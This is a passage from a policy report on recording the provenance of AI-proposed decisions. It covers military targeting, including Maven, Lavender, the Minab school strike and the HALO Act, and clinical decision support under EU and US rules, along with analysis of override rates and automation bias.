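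The Pentagon's principle of traceability has a wider scope, covering planning software as well as weapons. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. Under it, staff should understand the technology they use, and auditors should be able to examine its methods, data sources and design documents. An auditor might learn from those documents how Maven generally ranks targets, but would need a record of the nomination itself, which the principle doesn't mention, to find out who nominated a particular building.

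The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It expressly counts decision support systems as military AI. It repeats the call for auditable methods and data, and under it states should train the people who use or approve these systems to reduce automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't require states to log individual proposals or even individual approvals.

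British policy has a similar gap. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires clear human responsibility for AI systems throughout their lifecycle, and human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a more detailed directive issued in 2024, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess and manage the risks of each system. These duties cover the system and the people in charge of it, so a unit could comply and still have no record of who first nominated a target.

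International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it does not require them to keep a log. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons might have added that requirement, but they take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Midway through the November 2026 review conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes this instrument as having no clear content and no settled legal status.

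Even if the treaty negotiations had succeeded, the treaty might not have covered Maven. The negotiators' working text described an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system falls outside that description if an officer approves each target, however little she examines the proposal. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover such systems either, since it excludes those used only for military purposes.

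### The House and Senate proposals

In 2026 members of Congress proposed two changes that would come closer to requiring a provenance record. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the provision covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. It lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to engage.

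Maven does most of those things, so this wording would almost certainly cover it. "Materially influence" also covers a system that ranks or filters targets without formally recommending any. The magazine's account mentions guidelines but no list of required records, so the Pentagon would decide what staff have to log.

By 15 October 2026, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text for the president to sign, and a provision that one committee adds can change or be dropped before then.

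The second proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it as S. 4697 on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Like the House provision, it has no legal force unless it becomes law. It would require each system it covers to create and maintain "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", detailed enough to review compliance after an engagement.

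Those few words cover some of the nine fields of a provenance record better than others.

| Field | Would the HALO Act require it? |
|---|---|
| The case as it stood | Yes, on a natural reading of "target selection data" |
| Initial judgement | No, unless the software asks for one and so turns it into an operator action |
| Proposal and model version | Probably the proposal; the clause doesn't mention the version |
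| Display | No |
| What the operator opened | Only if the Pentagon counts opening a file as an action |
| Response | Yes |
| Edit | Yes |
| Stated reason | Unclear, since "decision logic" may mean only the software's |
| Final approval | Yes, and the record must include the accountable commander |

The clause would let an investigator establish that Maven listed a building and an officer accepted it. It wouldn't show whether the officer had already chosen the building, because the bill doesn't require a record of her initial judgement or of when the proposal reached her screen.

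A force has to keep enough detail for review after an engagement, but a target that staff reject never leads to one. This leaves another gap, because a command could argue that it may discard rejected proposals. If it did, the log would contain only accepted proposals, and the acceptance rate calculated from it would always be 100%.

It is unclear whether the clause covers Maven. The clause applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets or courses of action. Maven performs those functions, but the bill doesn't define "weapon system", and Pentagon lawyers could argue that planning software isn't one. The bill's list of prohibited uses, which includes removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons, applies more broadly to any AI the department uses. Giving the records clause the same scope would settle the question.

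The House wording covers Maven but does not specify which records to keep. The Senate wording lists the records but may not cover Maven, so combining the two would produce a much stronger rule than either.

The HALO Act would also require officials to verify, before fielding a system, that it has "secure logging to enable traceability". Most semi-autonomous systems would be exempt from that review, though the general duty to keep records would still apply to them. Testing "may include" checking whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Because this check is optional, it is a weak safeguard against the behaviour that Kahn and colleagues measured in the West Point cadets.

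The bill also makes a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. An admiral could therefore be accountable for a target that a captain approved and the admiral never saw. The log needs to name both the accountable officer and the person who examined the proposal, so that readers don't mistake one for the other.

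### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an air strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Amnesty International UK bases this finding on video, satellite images and interviews with three independent sources. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from open sources and interviews, and reported that at least one American missile struck the school. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all.

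Satellite images show that the building had changed long before the war. It was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis reported by the Air Force Times. The Washington Post's analysis, republished by The Inquirer (2026), found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had a website and active social media accounts.

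Anyone can check those facts from public evidence. But the public account of what went wrong inside the targeting process comes mainly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

Investigators found two failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site, which the military still listed as a naval facility. The people preparing the strike never saw the analyst's note because it was in a tool that didn't connect with the systems they used.

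In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources describe a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Both reports could be true. A general warning that an entry is old gives a commander reason to check it again, but the analyst's note would have shown what had changed.

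### What role did AI play?

Early accounts mostly cleared the software. Investigators had examined whether AI or other data tools caused the error, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have done so, and Semafor's sources blamed people. A human reviewer with outdated information and no comparison of old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

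Later accounts gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing factors, although the article's headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

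These accounts could all be true. Maven may have recommended the site, a person may have approved it, and the error may have begun with a database entry that predated both steps. "A human made the final call" identifies the approver. "Maven recommended it" may identify the originator, but only if no analyst had already put the building on a strike list. "The data was out of date" explains why Maven or the approver could have misidentified a school as a naval facility.

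The officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause may also have meant only that the software had not malfunctioned. A program that ranks naval targets is working correctly when it puts a building labeled "naval facility" near the top of the list. But it has still influenced the choice if planners would otherwise have left the building for later, when somebody might have looked at a new photograph.

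A provenance record could answer most of the open questions:

| Question | Entry needed | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the database call it a naval facility? | The source and date of the classification | The classification was out of date |
| Who or what first nominated it for attack? | The first nomination, with the time and any software version | Maven recommended it, according to Bloomberg's reporting |
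| Did Maven's ranking move it up the list? | Its position before and after the ranking | None |
| Who saw the warning about old data? | What each screen displayed and how the user responded | Senior commanders bypassed such warnings, according to CNN's sources |
| Did anyone read the 2019 note? | A link from the site's entry to the note, and a list of who opened it | Strike planners didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times |
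| Who approved the strike? | The final approval, including the evidence presented | A human, in Petraeus's opinion |

The first two rows need separate entries. An analyst who classified the building as naval years ago, possibly accurately at the time, did not propose bombing it in 2026. If the record treated the old classification as the nomination, it would name the wrong originator and leave out whatever Maven did.

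### What a record would not have prevented

Even if a complete record had existed on 28 February, the missile might still have hit the school, because recording the wrong classification would not have corrected it. The record would have helped investigators afterwards, but commanders needed to see the date of the evidence before they approved the strike.

The HALO Act deals with this more directly in its clause on screens than in its clause on records. Systems would have to give operators timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". At Minab, that might have meant a notice that nobody had reviewed the site for years. But if CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings and commanders went ahead anyway. A stricter system could block a target from moving forward until someone had opened a recent image. That would be a rule about approval,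 and the record would show only whether staff had followed it.

The 2019 note is a harder case because a provenance graph can't include a note from a tool its software doesn't connect to. The strike record would have looked complete without it. To link the two tools, both would have needed to use the same identifier for the building, and a change in one would have had to trigger a new review in the other. With that connection, the note might have prevented the strike even if nobody had recorded the proposal.

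A record also cannot replace people whose job is to look for civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. It is impossible to say whether its staff would have caught this particular building, but the school had its own website and was not hard to find.

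US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second system could catch errors that tired analysts miss, particularly if it compares new images with old ones, but it will probably repeat the first system's mistake if both use the same outdated database. The record should therefore show which sources each system used, so that a commander doesn't mistake two results based on the same outdated entry for independent confirmation.

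Finally, a record helps only if investigators can read it. CNN's sources said that Central Command had received the first version of the inquiry's report in April and restricted its findings to a handful of officers. They also said that, by early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN instead that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Neither explanation has given the public the order of events.

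### Two accounts of Lavender

The argument over Israel's Lavender system is about how long people spend on a machine's proposals. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate.

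One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. According to the sources, officers often checked only that a junior suspect was a man. Even when done carefully, this check would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake but not a male civilian.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions. An unnamed Israeli intelligence official said in a December 2024 *Washington Post* report that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the military's data-processing systems.

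The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the military's statement describes what analysts must do and the officers described what they did. An officer can follow the rules by signing off on each recommendation after looking at it for 20 seconds. The sign-off rule is therefore a poor answer to the charge. The claim that analysts examine each target independently would be a good answer if the records supported it.

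For each strike, a provenance record would show whether Lavender supplied the name, which other intelligence the analyst opened, and how long the analyst had it open before approving. It would also have to include the names that analysts rejected. The military's account would look much stronger if analysts turned down a substantial share after reading other sources, while the officers' account would look much stronger if analysts rejected only women. Neither the military nor the officers have published such records, so outsiders can only compare the testimony of six anonymous witnesses with the military's defense of its own conduct.

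### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have stronger reasons than hospitals to keep such records secret. A full record might reveal an informant, the sharpness of a satellite's images or the threshold above which software flags a building. An enemy who obtained it could learn how to hide real targets or build convincing decoys.

These are reasons to limit who can read the record, not to avoid keeping one. The HALO Act's audit provision would give access to personnel with the necessary clearance. After a disaster, a command could also publish some entries without naming an informant or a satellite, such as the age of the newest image anyone consulted, whether a person or software first nominated the site, and whether anyone saw a warning. Those entries might supply part of the unclassified account of Minab that about two dozen Democratic senators have demanded.

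If records must stay secret, a command could put them in a hash chain and send each day's hashes to an inspector general or a congressional committee. The hashes would reveal nothing about the targets, but the recipient could later use them to check the records for tampering. They wouldn't help if the command refused to hand over the records, and only a law or a court could force it to do so.

Another common objection is that keeping records slows people down, but how much it does depends on which fields someone has to fill in. Software can save the proposal, its version, the display and the operator's clicks without slowing anyone down. At Solozobov's upper estimate of 20 kilobytes per full record, records for the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would take up about 260 megabytes, excluding images.

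A written reason takes longer, and an initial judgement longer still. If staff spent five extra minutes per target on reasons and corrections, 340 targets a day would take about 28 hours, or three and a half eight-hour shifts. If an analyst also spent half an hour judging each target before seeing Maven's proposal, the command would need another 170 hours a day, or about 21 shifts. These times are guesses, and there are fewer qualified analysts than Maven's 100,000 users. The actual workload would also be higher, because staff would have to examine the targets they rejected as well as those they struck.

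A command could reduce the workload by collecting initial judgements for a random tenth of proposals. In a campaign with 13,000 proposals, that would give it 1,300 from which to estimate a switch rate. The estimate would show how strongly Maven influenced its users' decisions in general, but the command would probably have no initial judgement for a given strike that later caused a scandal.

For some weapons, even a few seconds is too long to spend recording an initial judgement. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles can't do this for each one. The HALO Act already exempts many supervised defensive systems from its advance review, and a rule on initial judgements could exempt them too. The software could still save what it detected and what the crew did.

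Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another's work, while an AI may weigh the same considerations in a way that nobody can follow. A record of the inputs and the ranking wouldn't explain the reasoning in between. But it would let investigators rerun the same version of Maven with a corrected entry, such as the Minab building listed as a school, and see whether it still recommended the building as a target.

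Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but warned in the same article that controls could lead to missed opportunities if officials are slow to relax them as AI improves. This concern is serious for a mobile launcher that may drive away within minutes, but it has little bearing on the Minab school, which had stood in the same place for years. An analyst could have looked at a current photograph of the school and recorded what it showed well before the war began.

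## What must hospitals and software makers record when AI advises clinicians?

The EU AI Act covers most of the software that proposes diagnoses and treatments in European hospitals. It will require manufacturers to build in automatic logging and hospitals to keep the logs, starting in August 2028 for most medical products. Neither the Act nor the main American rules require anyone to record what a doctor thought before she saw the AI's proposal.

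### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Medical software usually counts as high-risk because it is, or is part of, a medical device that an independent body must approve before sale. Annex III of the Act also lists particular uses as high-risk, such as the triage of emergency patients. In their paper *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most diagnostic tools and decision support systems in hospitals to count as high-risk.

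Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
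| 26 | Deployer | Trained overseers, monitoring, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, help monitor the product after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. If Dr Lind's hospital buys a system that logs no more than this, the log would probably show that version 3.2 proposed ceftriaxone at 14:05. It might not show her response, because the article doesn't mention clinicians' responses. One manufacturer might treat rising overrides as a warning sign and log every override, while another might log only crashes, missing inputs and low-confidence results.

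Article 12 requires the log to identify people only for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from a camera against a database, and not for a system that proposes a cancer diagnosis. Logs for remote biometric identification must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the "natural persons involved in the verification of the results". Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it.

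Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias), and disregard or reverse its output. A manufacturer would therefore have to give Lind a way to reject the ceftriaxone. It could also warn her about automation bias on every screen without anyone calculating her switch rate.

Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A related duty on AI literacy became weaker in 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

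The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for medicine. If an AI misses a cancer in January and the radiologist accepts its result, the cancer may not be found until the following year. National law may require longer retention, and hospitals commonly keep patients' charts for many years, but the software's log may not be part of the chart. Each party must keep only the logs it controls, so if the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may need a contract that gives it access. According to Dennstädt and colleagues, breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

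### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. That law took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
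|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including most diagnostic software |

The first row could affect medical logs. The Commission may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection. These include the articles on building logging into the system, human oversight and the provider's retention of logs. Article 26 is not included, so hospitals would still have to keep their logs, but those logs might contain less.

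A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could buy a system in 2030 that has no Article 12 log. This exemption matters less if manufacturers redesign their products often, and AI software tends to change quickly.

The military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who owns it. A triage program made and used only for combat medics would fall outside the Act. If the manufacturer also sold it to city hospitals, the civilian version would have to comply.

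Technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into a list of events. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026. It includes events that help a deployer monitor a system, which might include a clinician's overrides. But "natural persons involved in review" appears only in the part on remote biometric identification, as in the Act. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, manufacturers would use risk management to decide which events to log, so hospitals using different compliant products could still get very different records.

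The European draft relies partly on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the logged information. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, but that neither document was finished. A third draft covers human oversight, and its public consultation in Germany ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Following a standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements.

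Hospitals have more time to prepare for the Act than they expected, and many need it. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

### What American rules cover

The United States has no law that formally requires independent audits of clinical AI (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026, *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*), but several narrower federal rules affect what hospitals record.

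The most relevant rule is 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which covers the certification of electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in Medicare payments, so the major suppliers seek certification. The current version dates from 2024 and divides decision support into two kinds. "Evidence-based" support follows explicit rules, such as a reminder that patients with diabetes need an eye test. "Predictive" support uses a model that has learned from data, as most clinical AI does.

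For evidence-based support, the software must let users give feedback on an intervention. It must also let authorised staff export the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location in a machine-readable format. A hospital could easily calculate an override rate from those six items, but not a switch rate, because the export doesn't include an initial judgement.

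The export requirement covers simple reminders but not predictive support, such as machine-learning predictions. The 2024 rule instead required developers to supply a long description of each predictive model they provide, including its training data, intended use and known risks. A hospital could therefore learn a lot about how a sepsis model was built but have no certified way to export records of what its doctors did with the alerts.

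In December 2025 the health department proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would drop these descriptions, which officials call "model cards". Dropping them wouldn't close the gap in the export requirement, so a hospital that wants records of its doctors' responses to AI alerts should ask for them in its contract with the supplier.

The security rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies to any software that handles identifiable patient data, including AI. Hospitals must have ways to record and examine activity in those systems. Because the rule is meant to protect patients' information, a typical log shows who opened a chart and when. This can help establish whether Lind looked at the allergy history before she approved an order, but the rule doesn't require the log to link that chart access to a proposal.

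| Information about one decision | EU Article 12 | US certification rule, evidence-based support only | HIPAA audit controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement | No | No | No |
| Proposal | Probably | Yes | Not specified |
| Charts the clinician opened | No | No | Usually |
| Response to the proposal | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Reason | No | Only if the user gives feedback | No |
| Name of the clinician | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes | Usually |

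American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

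The FDA's test covers whether a doctor could check the basis for a recommendation, not whether she did, so a product can pass without logging whether anyone opened the explanation. A single recommendation also leaves less evidence of her review than a list does. If Lind picks the third of five options, that suggests she compared at least some of them, but accepting the only option on the screen takes one click, however carefully she considered it.

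Since January 2025, California clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the message. If Lind reviews an AI's draft about a blood test and sends it unchanged, the patient may see only Lind's name.

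The exemption makes sense if she checks the draft, since she can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. But the statute doesn't set a minimum for a review or specify how a clinic should prove that one took place. A clinic that saved the draft, the sent version and the time between them could at least detect messages sent within a second or two of being drafted.

### Recorded changes in a Shenzhen hospital

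A hospital can go further than these rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-bed ward at a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Shenzhen. The hospital runs the language model DeepSeek on its own computers. Among other tasks, the model proposes a "syndrome differentiation", which matches a patient's symptoms to one of the patterns that guide treatment in that tradition.

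Software first compares the proposal with the patient's symptoms and test results and raises an alert if they conflict. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reviews the proposal beside the original data and has three choices:

- Accept it as it stands.
- Modify it and record a reason.
- Reject it and write a new differentiation without the AI.

The system automatically logs every override for audit. The chart always contains the version that the physician approved.

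This workflow distinguishes edits from rejections, which many logs don't. It also makes acceptance the easiest choice, because physicians have to write a reason or a whole new assessment only when they disagree with the model. Nurses must also consult a physician before overriding a diagnostic or treatment recommendation. This is a sensible precaution against untrained overrides, but a tired nurse with a vague doubt may let the recommendation stand.

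The physician also sees the proposal before giving a view, so even a perfect log couldn't show how often the model changed her mind.

Peng and colleagues compared 108 patients before the system started with 108 afterwards. Documentation time fell from 47 to 19 minutes per patient per day, and the median response time to an alert fell from 8.4 to 2.1 minutes. These results cover the whole package of sensors, robots and software in the ward. The paper doesn't report how many proposals were accepted, modified or rejected, although the override log should make them easy to count.

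### The fall from 87.64% to 33.29%

In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), a formula, rather than clinicians, made every decision to accept or override the AI. The reported fall in the override rate, from 87.64% to 33.29%, therefore doesn't show that clinicians trusted the system, although hospitals and suppliers often interpret a low override rate that way.

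The researchers took 6,689 cardiovascular cases from MIMIC-III, an archive of records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, proposed a diagnosis for each case and rated both its own confidence and how clearly it had explained itself. The researchers then measured how closely the proposal resembled the diagnosis that doctors had documented. When the model rated its explanation as highly clear, the formula was:

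Score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

A diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters scored 1 for length, and any other diagnosis scored 0.7. The study counted the proposal as overridden if the total score fell below 0.55. It used different weights and higher thresholds for less clear explanations.

Suppose the model reports maximum confidence in a diagnosis of suitable length that has a similarity of only 0.1 to the doctors' diagnosis. The score is 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73, so the formula accepts the diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.75, the formula would have overridden it. Yu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds repeatedly and attribute the fall in overrides to that tuning and to refinements of the model. The two percentages therefore can't show how much the diagnoses improved.

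The same problem affects the study's breakdown by model confidence. The formula overrode 1.7% of proposals when the model's confidence was 90–99%, and 99.3% when it was 70–79%. Confidence had the largest weight in most versions of the formula, so a strong relationship between confidence and overrides was almost inevitable. Yu and colleagues nevertheless present it as evidence of how clinicians respond to confidence.

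The formula also couldn't run on a live case in this form, because calculating similarity requires the documented diagnosis. A doctor who already had that diagnosis wouldn't need the proposal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the clarity ratings came from the model itself, and they leave a comparison with real physicians' overrides to future work. The formula may still be useful for deciding which proposals to send for closer review, if someone finds a substitute for the missing diagnosis.

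Even a real fall in overrides can be good or bad. Suppose the AI gives Lind 100 proposals in March and 100 in April, and 12 are wrong each month.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals she overrode | 30 | 10 |
| Correct proposals she overrode | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong proposals she accepted | 0 | 8 |

Her override rate fell by two-thirds from March to April. She rejected 12 fewer correct proposals but accepted eight more wrong ones. If the correct proposals she rejected in March concerned minor dose changes, while the wrong ones she accepted in April missed heart attacks, her patients were much better off in March, which the override rate alone wouldn't show.

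### Connecting an alert to what happened next

Many proposals for better clinical logs concentrate on the software. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, outline a system that would log the clinician's question, the medical sources it retrieved and the steps it took to reach its answer. It would also log each update to its library of guidelines, so that an auditor could see what medical knowledge was available at the time. This would help if a recommendation relied on an outdated guideline. But the workflow ends when the answer reaches the clinician, so it would need another step to record what she did with it. Alu and Oluwadare haven't built a prototype.

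Al-Horani and Tadesse want hospitals to monitor AI continuously. They suggest investigating if, for example, a standard measure of how well the model separates sick from healthy patients falls by more than 5%. They list over-reliance by clinicians among the ways clinical AI can fail, but their numerical triggers all concern the model, its data or the time since its last training. Doctors could therefore gradually stop checking the model's answers without setting off any of these triggers.

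A project in Nairobi came closer to linking the two. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, published a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for something the clinician should look at before going on. It checks again after the clinician changes the record, so the sequence of colours shows whether a red warning led to a change.

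The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its warnings. About 40% of their visits ended with a red warning still in place, compared with about 20% for clinicians who could see the warnings. The silent group matters because clinicians often correct a record without prompting, and reviewers who had only a log of displayed warnings would credit all those corrections to the AI.

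A warning that turns green shows only that the model no longer flags the new entry, and the model may be wrong. Penda and OpenAI therefore also had independent physicians review a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI supplied the underlying model and helped run the study, so a replication by people without a stake in the product would be useful.

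### Are recorded reasons any good?

Drug alerts, most of which follow simple rules, have the longest history of override records. In a 2018 study of alerts for hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 73% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug warnings. Across all the types of alert they studied, reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. That share was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings but only 2% for suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidney function, a difference that a single override rate for the hospital would not show.

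The reviewers had to look at patients' records to make those judgements because a reason chosen from a menu gives very little information. "Benefit outweighs risk" fits almost any override. "Patient has taken this drug safely before" is much more useful because an auditor can look for an earlier prescription. A clinician who chooses "Will monitor" commits to something that can be checked against later blood tests.

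A hospital could use this difference to test its own records. It could sample overrides and count how many reasons mention a fact about the patient, how many of those facts the chart supports, and how many promised tests took place. If most doctors choose the first reason on the menu, the hospital could shuffle the order for a week and see whether their reasons change. It would take a trial to find out whether having to give a reason changes the decision itself.

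Most systems also ask for a reason only when someone departs from a proposal. If Lind accepts the wrong antibiotic, the record doesn't explain why, although an investigator would need that explanation more than one for a harmless override. Asking for a reason every time would add a lot of typing. A short question on a random sample of acceptances, such as which finding best supports the diagnosis, would give auditors some of the same information with less typing.

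### Does AI output belong in the patient's chart?

Lind's colleagues read the chart to treat the patient, and few of them will see the software's log. If the AI estimated a 30% risk of a serious complication and Lind chose surgery anyway, the surgeon on the next shift may need both the estimate and her reason for discounting it in the chart.

Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, recommend that the record identify any patient-specific AI output the clinician reviewed and state its main limitations and how the clinician interpreted it. They would require more detail when the AI has more influence on the decision. Their example is a tool for a patient considering bowel surgery.

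| What the tool does | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Shows a leaflet that a clinician has approved | The source text, the released version and the clinician's sign-off |
| Answers questions about the leaflet | Important answers, corrections and questions passed to staff |
| Gives the patient's own risk of complications | Also the source of the inputs, the model version, the estimate, its uncertainty and the clinician's interpretation |
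| Ranks the treatments | Also the basis for the ranking and its influence on the decision |

The last entry is the hardest to fill in unless the surgeon noted her preferred treatment before opening the ranking. Koliou and colleagues based their scheme on published research and their own discussions, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps clinicians or catches errors.

Hospitals have good reasons to keep some AI output out of the chart. A model might produce a new risk score every few minutes, and hundreds of scores would bury the notes a doctor needs. Errors can also spread. If an AI's mistaken "history of heart failure" enters the chart without a label, another doctor may copy it into a referral, and a second AI may treat it as fact. Labels would reduce this danger if they showed which text came from software and whether anyone had confirmed it, and if they survived copying and pasting.

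Under HIPAA, American patients can generally see records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. This may include an AI's score even if the hospital stores it in a separate log outside the chart. A patient who asks for her records could then receive a risk estimate with no explanation of why her doctor disagreed with it.

A workable approach is for hospitals to put AI output in the chart when it bears on a decision about the patient, along with the clinician's response, and keep the rest in the log. The chart entry needs a reference number for the matching log entry. Lind's note might read "AI proposed ceftriaxone; accepted because of severity", and an investigator could use the number to find the exact proposal, the model version and the amoxicillin she had first chosen. The hospital would have to keep both records for the same length of time. Otherwise, six months later, the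 note could refer to a log entry that no longer exists.

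## Who answers for a decision that a machine proposed?

If Dr Lind accepts the system's recommendation of ceftriaxone and the drug harms her patient, she can't escape a lawsuit by showing that the software proposed it. In both medicine and war, the person who approves a proposal answers for it much as if it had been their own idea. Their hospital or government, and sometimes the software's manufacturer, may also have to answer. A provenance record seldom changes who has to answer, but it can change what they can prove. The main exception is European data protection law, under which a machine's score can itself count as the decision.

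### Verifying a target

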